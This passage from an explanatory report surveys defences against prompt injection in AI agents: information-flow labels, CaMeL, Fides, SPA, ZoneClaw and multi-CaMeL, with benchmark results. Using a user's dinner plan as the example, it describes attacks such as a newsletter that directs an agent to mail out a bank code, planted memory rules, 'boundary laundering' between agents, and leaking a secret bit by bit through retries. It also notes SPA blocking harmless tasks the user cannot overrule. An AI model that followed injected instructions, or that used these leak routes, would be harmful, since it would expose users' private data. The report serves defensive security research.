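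Limiting an agent to a few websites reduces the number of people who can put text in front of it, but some untrusted content can remain. An approved restaurant site, for example, may show reviews by strangers. A temporary chat prevents an attack from creating a lasting memory, but Marta should check whether it can still read her existing memories and connected accounts before she relies on it.

### Filters or architecture

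OpenAI largely agrees with David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security commentary, says that AI companies were suggesting only a few months earlier that they could fix the problem. The remaining disagreement is about how far an agent's safety should be allowed to depend on a model or filter that usually works.

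OpenAI relies heavily on training, supported by other safeguards. It built an automated attacker by rewarding a language model for finding injections that worked against its browser agent. The attacker could test each injection in a simulation and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist them.

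This approach has the advantage of keeping agents useful, since an assistant that can't read mail or act on an account can't do much of what people want. CaMeL's low utility in the AgentDojo tests shows how much strict isolation can limit an agent, though it might limit a more capable model less. Training also helps where restrictions on data and tools don't, for instance when a false web page would lead the assistant to give bad advice. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 suggest that trained resistance has improved considerably.

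Critics reply that attackers choose their attempts, so an average success rate is a poor predictor of a determined attacker's success. Willison notes that sellers of filters often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. Even if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. Researchers have also broken most of 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to them. In March 2026, OpenAI itself reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, which leaves fewer obvious signs for a filter to detect.

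The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. People can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can fix a technical flaw in its product, so the comparison seems to shift responsibility to users. The article says that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify while the flaw remains.

The two sides are closer in practice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that "instructions alone are a weak defense" and recommends limiting both what an agent can read and what it can do. It adds that requiring approval before the agent sends a message doesn't remove its access to sensitive records or close other routes by which they could leak. Lockdown Mode follows the same reasoning, but users have to turn it on.

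The critics' case is stronger when Marta can't make the information private again. If her diagnosis leaks once, a low average failure rate won't help her, so she should keep it out of any session that could send it to a stranger. Trained resistance is enough for a restaurant search that has no access to her accounts, because the worst likely result is a bad recommendation. For her bank code, she should follow David C's advice that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

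### Splitting the dinner into sessions

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. Each step of Marta's dinner can likewise have its own permissions.

| Step | What it can read | What it can do | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar check, by ordinary code | Free and busy times, without descriptions | Nothing else | Her free evenings |
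| Restaurant search, in a fresh session | Web pages, a district and "low-salt meals" | Open pages without her logins or memory | Up to five restaurants |
| Message to Tomas, in a fresh session | Marta's request and her free evenings | Write one message, to Tomas only | The message |
| Reading the answer, in a fresh session | Tomas's reply and the evenings offered | Nothing else | One of those evenings, or "other" |
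| Booking, by ordinary code | Evening, time, number of guests, dietary need | Book and invite Tomas, after Marta approves | A confirmation |

Marta picks a restaurant from the list before the assistant writes to Tomas. The restaurant's name came from a web page and could contain an instruction, so the model that writes the message receives only a placeholder. Ordinary code then inserts the name, as in the dual LLM design, and Marta can check it before the message goes out.

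No model in this arrangement has all three properties. The session that searches reads strangers' pages and makes web requests, but the only personal facts it has are a district and a diet. The session that writes to Tomas has Marta's free evenings but reads nothing from outsiders. The session that reads his reply can't send anything. If Tomas asks a question or suggests lunch instead, that session returns "other" and Marta answers him herself.

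An attacker could still do some harm. A restaurant might get onto the list by falsely advertising low-salt meals, so Marta should check with it before she goes. Someone who had taken over Tomas's account could accept an evening in his name. Neither could reach Marta's diagnosis, salary, bank code or interview through these sessions.

In exchange, Marta loses much of the assistant's flexibility. The assistant can't search old mail for what Tomas likes to eat, and it can't avoid a late dinner the night before her interview, because it doesn't know about the interview. She also has to choose the restaurant and approve the message and the booking, whereas a single session with full access could have done everything after one request.

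Few users would set up five steps for one dinner, so a developer would have to build the procedure into the assistant. With an ordinary commercial product, Marta can get most of the benefit by searching for restaurants in a temporary chat with no connected accounts, then checking her calendar and writing to Tomas herself. If she already knows a suitable restaurant, she can skip the search, and the only outside text the assistant needs to read is Tomas's reply.

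## Tracking where data may go during a task

The five sessions for Marta's dinner are safe because a developer decided in advance what each one could read and whom it could contact. That works only for tasks the developer foresaw. Information-flow control makes the same decisions while the task runs. The software labels every piece of data with its origin and permitted recipients, and the model can't change these labels even if an attacker fools it. Ordinary code checks the labels whenever the agent tries to use a tool.

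### Confidentiality and integrity

A confidentiality label records who may receive a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trustworthy. Both labels are necessary because neither can be inferred from the other. Marta's note containing her bank code is confidential and trusted, because she wrote it herself. A restaurant's web page is public and untrusted, because a stranger wrote it. An email from Tomas is confidential but still untrusted, because somebody may have taken over his account.

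The basic rules come from two models developed in the 1970s. The Bell-LaPadula model protects confidentiality. A program may not read data above its clearance or copy secret data where people with a lower clearance could read it. The Biba model reverses these rules to protect integrity, so that unreliable data can't influence anything that has to be reliable. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies both models to agents. In Marta's case, Bell-LaPadula keeps her bank code away from strangers, and Biba prevents a stranger's newsletter from determining whom her assistant writes to.

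Under a strict version of Biba, an assistant that can send mail would not be allowed to read a stranger's email. Agents usually follow a looser version that lets them read anything, but the session's label becomes stricter as they read, and some actions become unavailable.

### How labels combine

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), a group at Microsoft, give the rules in mathematical form. In a simplified notation, a label is a pair (i, R). The number i is 0 if the source is trusted and 1 if it isn't, and R is the set of people who may read the data. When a model reads two pieces of data, whatever it writes next could contain something from either, so the output gets a combined label:

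(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (max(i₁, i₂), R₁ ∩ R₂)

One untrusted source is enough to make the result untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result.

Before an action with outside effects, such as sending mail, the code makes two checks. If the session's label is (i, R) and the message would go to a set of people C, the code permits the tool call only when

i = 0 and C ⊆ R.

The condition on i prevents an injected instruction from triggering the action, and the condition on C prevents the data from reaching anyone who is not allowed to have it.

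### Marta's dinner with labels

Suppose the assistant does the whole task in one session, Marta has already chosen the restaurant, and the assistant's memory holds only a note she wrote about her diet. Her request starts out as trusted and public, the default Costa and colleagues use for user messages. The table shows how the session's label changes after each read.

| What the assistant reads | Label of that data | Session's label afterwards |
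|---|---|---|
| Marta's request | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| Her diet note | Trusted; Marta, the restaurant | Trusted; Marta, the restaurant |
| Her free evenings | Trusted; Marta, Tomas, the restaurant | Trusted; Marta, the restaurant |
| Tomas's last email | Untrusted; Marta, Tomas | Untrusted; Marta |
| A newsletter from the same mail search | Untrusted; Marta, its publisher | Untrusted; Marta |
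| The note with her bank code | Trusted; Marta | Untrusted; Marta |

The assistant read the last item because the newsletter contained a hidden instruction to find a login code and mail it to the publisher. The model followed the instruction and was allowed to open the note. But the call to send the mail failed both checks, because the session was untrusted and the publisher wasn't among its permitted readers, so the theft failed even though nothing had detected the instruction as an attack.

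Now suppose the mail search returns only Tomas's email, and the assistant writes him an invitation containing a date, a time and the restaurant's name. The code blocks this too, for the same reasons. The session became untrusted when the assistant read Tomas's email, and Tomas isn't a permitted reader because the session also contains a note meant only for restaurants. The invitation doesn't mention Marta's diet, but the code can't determine which parts of the context window influenced the model's words, so it treats all of them as if they did. FlowSeal, which has a second model read each outgoing message, would probably have allowed this one.

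### Declassification and endorsement

To release the invitation, somebody with the authority has to relax the rules. Zhou and Zhang distinguish two ways to do this. Declassification lets restricted data go to a new recipient, and endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected action. The invitation needs both, and Marta can grant both by approving its exact text and recipient. The code then gives that text a new label (trusted; Marta, Tomas). The session's label does not change, so the next message needs its own approval.

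An attacker could use prompt injection to try to make the agent declassify data. One defense is robust declassification, which allows releases only from a trusted session. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example policy for a chat tool. The tool sends a message if the session is trusted or if every member of the chat may already read the content. Otherwise, it asks the user whether to send it and lists the people who would gain access to the content.

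This policy protects well against theft but poorly against oversharing, because it treats every release from a trusted session as intentional. If the assistant had read only Marta's own notes, the policy would let it tell Tomas about her kidney disease. An agent with sensitive data should therefore check the recipients in every session, including trusted ones. In Microsoft's own example, a business assistant reads an email from one colleague about unreleased sales figures and a question from another who is merely curious. Nobody has attacked the assistant, but the recipient check still stops it from answering the question with the figures.

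### What noninterference promises

Noninterference is the strongest guarantee in this field. An agent satisfies it if outsiders can never see any difference between two runs that have the same public data but different secrets, which means the agent can't leak a secret. The integrity version varies the untrusted data instead and requires the protected actions to stay the same. Because language models are partly random, the comparison has to use the probability of each outcome.

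*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces a small programming language for agents and proves a guarantee of this kind for it. The guarantee covers any agent written in the language, even one that writes and runs its own code, but it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program ever finishes. A computer has checked the proofs.

Marta's assistant can't fully satisfy noninterference and still be useful. If she has an interview on Thursday, the assistant offers Tomas other evenings, so what he sees depends on her private calendar. The assistant can't arrange the dinner without revealing something about when she is free, so a practical system needs declassification, a way to permit limited releases of private information.

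Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than full noninterference. It covers secrets that the agent copies into an outgoing tool call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. They argue that full noninterference would effectively ban every publicly visible tool call after the agent had read something secret.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

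CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, would have let Marta's invitation through because it labels each value separately instead of the whole session. It extends the dual LLM design:

1. A planning model receives Marta's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language. For the dinner, the program might get her free evenings, find Tomas's latest email, extract the evening he prefers and create a calendar event.
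2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model never sees the data they return.
3. When the program needs a fact from a text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools, and stores the answer as a value.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy for that tool. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a policy is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny".

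*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes, but can't add a new one. The newsletter therefore couldn't make the assistant look for a bank code. It could still corrupt a value, as in the dual LLM design, and the policies are meant to catch this. For example, a policy could require that an invitation's recipient come from Marta's request or her contacts.

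The dinner date comes from Marta's free evenings, which Marta, Tomas and the restaurant may read, and from Tomas's email, which Marta and Tomas may read. Tomas may read both sources, so he may receive the date. The diet note isn't used to choose the date, so it doesn't restrict who may receive it. Marta doesn't have to approve anything, as long as the policy accepts a date from an untrusted source.

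#### Results and cost

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark and ran each task three times. They switched the policy checks on and off to measure their effect. The table also includes Randori, an agent they built in their own language. Randori's label checks are always on, but its plans may contain endorsements.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
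|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

On this benchmark, most of CaMeL's protection came from planning in advance, and most of its loss of utility came from the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning alone should defeat the attack. The policies matter more in the other 47, where the plan already contains a step the attacker could misuse. For example, if an attacker just had to change the account number in a payment Marta had requested, only the policies could stop the attack.

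Planning in advance also failed on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, which again gave the attacker control over the agent's actions.

With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about 19 to 27 percentage points in either direction. But other studies also found losses from strict checks. Label checks reduced the AgentDojo utility of another agent that plans in advance, built by Girrens and Wang, from 53.0% to 29.0%. Garby and colleagues reported that the number of workplace chat tasks completed by a system called TypeGuard fell from 15 to 8 out of 21, and that CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. CaMeL also had low utility in Wen and colleagues' comparison with AgentSys.

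Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest. The difference may come mainly from the policies, because developers can make them as strict or lenient as the application requires.

CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which compared several defences on AgentDojo. For each task, the planner may have to write a program, rewrite it after errors and call the second model several times.

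### Fides: hiding data from the planner

Costa and colleagues' Fides system keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. It carries labels through that loop and is designed to keep the session's label from becoming stricter than necessary.

When a tool returns a result, the code compares the label of each part with the session's label. If a part would make the session's label stricter, the code stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which works like a placeholder in the dual LLM design. The assistant could therefore forward an email without the model reading it. The contents keep their original label when the code passes them to another tool.

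If the model needs information from hidden text, it can send a question to an isolated model that has no tools and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. Fides records this restriction in the answer's label, because a short answer leaves little room for an attack. A policy may then endorse a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email while rejecting free text from the same email. Marta's assistant could request Tomas's preference among three evenings and receive only that. The session that read his reply in the divided version of her task worked the same way, but a developer had to prepare it in advance, which Fides doesn't require.

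Even a restricted answer can be unsafe. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a source may answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft is approved for release outside the company. That one-bit answer can release the whole document, so the developer has to restrict what an answer may authorise as well as its length.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With Fides's labels and variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded. With the checks on, none succeeded after the researchers excluded three that AgentDojo had counted by mistake or that the policies deliberately allowed.

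| Agent, with GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

These figures are the shares of tasks completed when there were no attacks. Fides did better than an ordinary agent with added label checks in every area except travel, but its scores were 16 to 46 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. The researchers call the loss modest, but the figure that best supports this, 6.3%, comes from a test with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, and with the policy checks switched off. The stronger model also helped with the checks on. Fides then completed 68% of the travel tasks, mainly because o1 was better at working with variables. Current models are probably even better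 at this.

The zero in the security test also needs some caution, because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore fitted the attacks perfectly, so the test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not what happens when they are wrong. The test also left out the restricted answers, because most of the tasks didn't need them.

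### Rules inside the database

CaMeL and Fides both rely on the software around the model to enforce their rules. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose building the rules into the systems that store the data, so that the rules apply to every agent, however it was built. Their prototype, FlowGuard, does this for databases. An administrator writes a rule about which rows may contribute to a result, and FlowGuard rewrites each query so that the database checks the rule while it computes the result.

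Ordinary access control can stop someone from reading a table. FlowGuard can also restrict how a query combines the table's rows. One of its example rules prevents public users from seeing any figure based on fewer than three people. Another rule, which guards against prompt injection, marks whether someone has checked each row's text and drops any result that depends on an unchecked row.

Recording the full origin of every result can make a database many times slower, so FlowGuard computes only what each rule requires. In early tests with one simple rule, it added almost no time to most queries, while two methods that record full origins added at least ten times as much.

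This is attractive for a company whose agents share a customer database, because the rules apply even if a developer forgets them. It helps Marta much less, because her facts are spread over mail, notes and a calendar run by different companies, and each would need its own version. The database also can't track a row after sending it to a model, and an agent could combine the results of several permitted queries into something that no single query would be allowed to return. Summers and colleagues list both limitations as open problems. Database rules therefore work best underneath a system like CaMeL or Fides, which can follow the data after it leaves the database.

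### Who decides on the labels and policies

Every guarantee so far depends on someone writing correct labels and sensible policies. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's security depends on a separate policy for each tool, so one carelessly written policy can leave a gap. CaMeL's policies can also include rules that go beyond comparing labels, such as requiring a payment to go to an account from a particular source. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests of CaMeL, partly because any selection would have been arbitrary.

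Software can work out some labels. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although they note that people may have shared it more widely. Microsoft suggests treating results from the open internet as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. Neither method shows who may know what is in Marta's notes. A cautious default would allow only Marta, so the assistant would have to ask her before sharing their contents with anyone else.

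A list of permitted readers also leaves out some of what contextual integrity requires, such as the purpose for which a reader may use the data. Marta's payroll office may use her salary information to pay her, but not to discuss it with Tomas. Listing her employer as a permitted reader would allow both uses.

Mistakes in labels can be hard to notice. Microsoft's developer version of Fides treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label the tool that reads Marta's notes, the system treats the notes as safe to publish. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges this and asks developers whether the default should be stricter. It should be, at least for personal agents, because a label that is too lenient leaks data without any visible sign, whereas users can see the failure when a label is too strict. A label can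 also become wrong later, and Zhou and Zhang warn that a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

If Marta asks her assistant to do whatever is on her to-do list, the assistant can't plan its actions until it has read the list. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on data the agent has yet to read. This was true of 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 42.9% of the workplace chat tasks and 43.8% of the banking tasks.

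Fides handles many of these tasks by restricting the isolated model's answers. For example, the model can read an email and choose from a fixed list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the message or sending an out-of-office reply. An attacker can influence the agent's choice but can't add to the list. CaMeL's planner can similarly write a program with several branches.

Randori's planner can endorse particular untrusted values in its plan before the agent reads any outside data. Without endorsement, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. But the planner chooses what to endorse, and nothing in the language prevents it from endorsing too much.

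Some requests may have no good solution. The TypeGuard paper, quoted by Garby and colleagues, observes that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggests asking the user. Asking is reasonable for a bank payment, but an assistant that asks about every item on a to-do list saves Marta little work.

### Leaks through the choice of action

The labels follow data from one value to another, but an agent's behaviour can reveal a secret without copying it. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program starts with the public value "Thursday is free" and changes it if Marta's calendar contains an interview. CaMeL marks the value as private only if the program changes it, so the value stays public when there is no interview. A message that depends on the value then goes out only when Marta has no interview, so anyone who doesn't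 receive it can guess that she has one.

An attacker who can't change CaMeL's program would have to find one that already has this form, so the gap is hard to exploit. Another gap is potentially worse, because CaMeL's planner tries again when a program fails, and the labels don't cover these retries. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and so reveal one bit of it. An attacker who could force enough attempts could recover the whole secret, which would take about 20 attempts for a six-digit login code.

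CaMeL censors the error messages that reach the planner, which reduces the leak but may not eliminate it. Randori avoids the loop by testing its program on artificial data until it works, and only then running it on the user's real data. This seems the better design, though a program that worked on artificial data can still fail on real data, and Randori can't then repair it.

Costa and colleagues accept leaks of this sort to keep the agent usable, and point out that web browsers make a similar compromise. Their guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages. Like leaks through the choice of links, these leaks matter much less for the clinic's letter than for the bank code.

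### False information that breaks no rule

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent made the attacker's payment while doing what the user had asked. Code could have stopped these attacks only by refusing all payments based on files, as it did when Garby and colleagues switched endorsement off.

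The CaMeL paper reports the same attack in its own tests and places it outside what the system is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an email makes the isolated model produce an empty summary. The user gets a useless answer, but no data goes where it shouldn't. Labels can't help here because they record where a statement came from, and a statement from an untrusted source may be true.

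A policy can require important facts to come from a source the user trusts. For example, Marta's assistant could take her clinic's telephone number only from her contacts and show her any other number with its source.

### Use in products by late 2026

Microsoft added Fides to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. It is still experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Its policies can block a tool call or require a person to approve it. If the model reads outside text directly, a single untrusted message makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that message. To avoid this, the software hides such text in variables by default, which requires extra calls to a second model.

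Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a terminal-based coding agent. The service that connects agents to GitHub can now label public projects as public and untrusted, and private projects as private and trusted. A session that has read both can't post publicly, which blocks the theft from private projects that Willison described. The labels are rather coarse, because a project labeled trusted may contain text that an employee copied from a stranger's email. Copilot CLI also doesn't check every tool yet.

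GitHub's automated workflows use a simpler method. GitHub assigns each comment or proposed code change an integrity level, based on its author's relationship to the project and whether the project has accepted the content. A gateway removes anything below a chosen level before the model sees it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter is based on a formal system of secrecy and integrity labels similar to the one in Fides. The filter gives strong protection against strangers, but a similar one on Marta's mailbox would hide every email sent by someone she doesn't know.

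These are all developer tools, and none protects the consumer assistants most people use. Someone who builds a personal agent with Microsoft's framework should label every tool before connecting any accounts, treat mail and web pages as untrusted, mark notes and memory as private, and keep the recipient check on in trusted sessions. The agent can then send a table booking to a restaurant without asking, while the code blocks any message that would send Marta's diagnosis to Tomas.

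## Keeping data restrictions in force across sessions and agents

Marta's assistant saves notes during one task and reads them during another. Labels that last for a single task therefore stop protecting her as soon as the assistant writes to its memory. But if every label is permanent, the restrictions build up until the assistant can hardly use what it remembers.

### How labels get lost or build up

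Suppose that on Monday Marta asks her assistant to summarize her mail, and on Tuesday to plan her week. On Wednesday she asks it to tell Tomas which evening suits her.

| Session | What the assistant reads | What it writes | Label if the software keeps labels | Label if saving erases them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The clinic's letter (untrusted; Marta, the clinic) and Tomas's email (untrusted; Marta, Tomas) | A note summarising both | Untrusted; Marta | Trusted; anyone |
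| Tuesday | Monday's note and her free evenings (trusted; Marta, Tomas, the restaurant) | A plan for the week | Untrusted; Marta | Trusted; anyone |
| Wednesday | Tuesday's plan | A message to Tomas | Untrusted; Marta, so the code blocks it | Trusted; anyone, so the code sends it |

The last column assumes that the software treats unlabelled memories as trusted and public, as Microsoft's developer version of Fides does with unlabelled tools. The message to Tomas could then mention Marta's check-up. If somebody had taken over Tomas's account, the software would also treat an instruction in Monday's email as Marta's own by Wednesday.

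Keeping the labels prevents both failures but also blocks a harmless message. Combining labels can only add restrictions, so a summary of many sources has almost no permitted readers. If Tomas may read 80% of Marta's notes and the assistant summarises ten of them at random, the chance that he may read the summary is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The problem is worse for an agent that loads its main memory files in every session, as OpenClaw does, because one untrusted entry in those files would make every later session untrusted from the start.

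Developers can avoid much of this by storing one note per source. On Wednesday the assistant could then load only Tomas's suggestion and Marta's free evenings, both of which Tomas is allowed to read. The session would still be untrusted, because splitting notes doesn't make an email reliable, so somebody would have to endorse the date.

Summaries can also leave out limits on what a user has approved. If Marta approves sending a report to one person, a later summary may record only that she approved the report. Zhou and Zhang list this as an open problem in their November 2026 review of access control. They suggest linking each statement in a summary to its evidence and recording which decisions that evidence may influence.

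### SPA: planning without reading old results

SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, keeps labels on stored results and hides the results themselves from the model that plans. It handles each request in five steps:

1. The planning model receives the request, a record of earlier requests and a short description of each stored result.
2. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. A step can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, question an isolated model, show something to the user, choose between branches or repeat an action.
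3. Before any tool runs, ordinary code works out the label of every value in the plan, including stored ones. If a tool call would break a rule, the software ends the request, and the planner doesn't get a second attempt.
4. The software runs the plan exactly as written. Only the isolated model interprets outside text, and its answers inherit every restriction on that text.
5. The software saves each result with its label and a description that the planner wrote before the result existed.

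The description lets a later planner find a result without reading anything an attacker wrote. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks the agent for an invoice on Monday and asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. Tuesday's planner gets only a description showing that an invoice is in storage, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't change the plan. The account number still has its untrusted label, so the code does not pass it to the payment tool.

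#### Threat model

The attacker may control web pages, mail and other content, and may supply a malicious tool. SPA trusts the user's request, the developer's labels and policies, and the record of which program each tool name refers to. It doesn't cover model errors unrelated to the flow of information, or leaks through the underlying computer system.

In SPA's ordinary mode, a malicious tool's description can still influence the planner. An optional mode hides these descriptions. In that mode, a model describes the tools it would need based on the request alone, and the software then looks for installed tools that match.

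#### Results

Girrens and Wang tested memory by splitting each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests and planting the attacks at the start. They ran each version of SPA on GPT-5.4 nano against 949 attacks.

| Version | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded | Available stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner reads stored results, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
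| Planner reads descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
| Planner reads descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |
| Tool descriptions also hidden, no label checks | 12.6% | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Tool descriptions also hidden, with label checks | 9.7% | 0.0% | 75.0% |

Hiding stored results reduced utility by only 3.4 percentage points, so an agent can usually find what it needs from a description. The reuse figures exclude cases in which an earlier request had failed to store anything. When those cases are included, SPA with label checks reused the right result 73.4% of the time.

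The label checks stopped many more runs, about 45%, mostly because a plan used outside data in an action that required trusted data. SPA has no way to endorse such data as trusted, so it would refuse to put the evening Tomas suggested into an invitation, and Marta couldn't overrule it. Hiding tool descriptions caused even more failures, because the software failed to match the invented tools to real ones in about three quarters of runs.

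The 0.2% in the table represents two attacks. In both, the code had already rejected the plan, so they seem to be scoring errors and the true result was probably zero. But few attacks succeeded even when the planner read stored results with no label checks. The attacks came from a benchmark without memory and weren't designed to wait for a later request, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of persistent labels well but gives little evidence of how much protection they add.

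Girrens and Wang give no figures for time or tokens. They suggest recovering some utility with separate labels for each field of a result, separate requirements for each argument of a tool, and endorsement limited to a particular use. SPA also depends on correct policies, and Girrens and Wang haven't tested what happens when a policy is wrong.

### ZoneClaw: remembering a claim without acting on it

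Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, trace the problem in OpenClaw to memory files that give every entry the same authority. They put a harmless writing rule into an agent's memory, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 unrelated tasks. It followed the rule in none of them when the user explicitly told it to do otherwise, but the user would have to know about the unwanted rule already.

A defence published in October 2026 divides memory into three zones. The policy zone contains the user's rules, and no part of the agent can edit it. The trusted zone contains facts the agent may act on. The untrusted zone contains claims from outside, each stored with its source.

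Four parts of the agent have different access to these zones. An observer reads outside content and may write only to the untrusted zone. A gatekeeper compares each claim with the other two zones and decides whether to move it into the trusted zone. A planner and an executor do the user's work without reading the untrusted zone.

Ma and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. Some planted a routing rule so that the agent would later copy its messages to an outsider, and others planted a false source so that it would later rely on the wrong website or seller. The later task always ran in a new session with no attacker present. Each test also included harmless facts that the agent had to remember, so a defence couldn't succeed by saving nothing.

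Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 trials to 6, and the agent completed its task in 458. It used fewer tokens than the four existing defences tested, though passing work between its parts took time. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of those defences still let 60 of 120 attacks succeed. That defence separates the part of the agent that reads from the part that acts, but a planted rule could pass between them in a summary. With ZoneClaw, almost all of the attackers' claims stayed in memory, but on Sonnet none reached the trusted zone.

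The gatekeeper's comparison of claims with trusted memory was essential. Without that context, it promoted 46 of 60 malicious claims, but the executor refused to act on most of them and only five attacks succeeded. Attackers who knew the design failed in all 30 trials, whether they planted false approval or split a rule into harmless-looking pieces. Those trials covered only one scenario and one model.

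ZoneClaw is easier to use than SPA because a model can promote useful facts to trusted memory, but this also makes its protection less certain. The gatekeeper might accept a false claim that contradicts nothing in trusted memory, such as a wrong telephone number for a new clinic. The zones also record only whether a memory is reliable, not who may receive it. Marta's diagnosis could be in the trusted zone because it is true, and the zones would not stop the executor from telling Tomas. A personal agent therefore also needs labels that specify who may receive each memory.

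### Passing restrictions between agents

Labels can also be lost within a single task if several agents share the work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent assigned work to a database agent and a messaging agent. CaMeL protected each agent, so none planned its actions after reading outside text. An attack still made the messaging agent send job applicants' details to an outsider.

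The attack worked because the coordinator inserted a summary of database text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as the user's instruction, so its planner processed the attacker's words as trusted input. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if agents can freely pass results to one another and any tool returns untrusted data, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

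Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into two parts. One contains the instruction, and ordinary code rejects it if any of it came from a tool. The other contains data, which keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planner. If Marta's coordinator asked a mail agent to write to Tomas, the instruction would be to send the attached text, and the text itself would be in the data part.

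Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. The 12.9% average comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though an attacker who adapted to it might succeed.

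In another benchmark, which used industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning in advance, and a developer who already accepts that loss has little reason not to separate the two parts.

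The tests used no rules about who may receive data, although multi-CaMeL preserves the information such rules need. They also covered only agents arranged in a tree, each starting afresh when its parent called it. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and retained conversations to future work, and warn that an agent's history may contain untrusted text that shouldn't enter its next job. They therefore haven't shown that a group of agents can all read Marta's memory safely.

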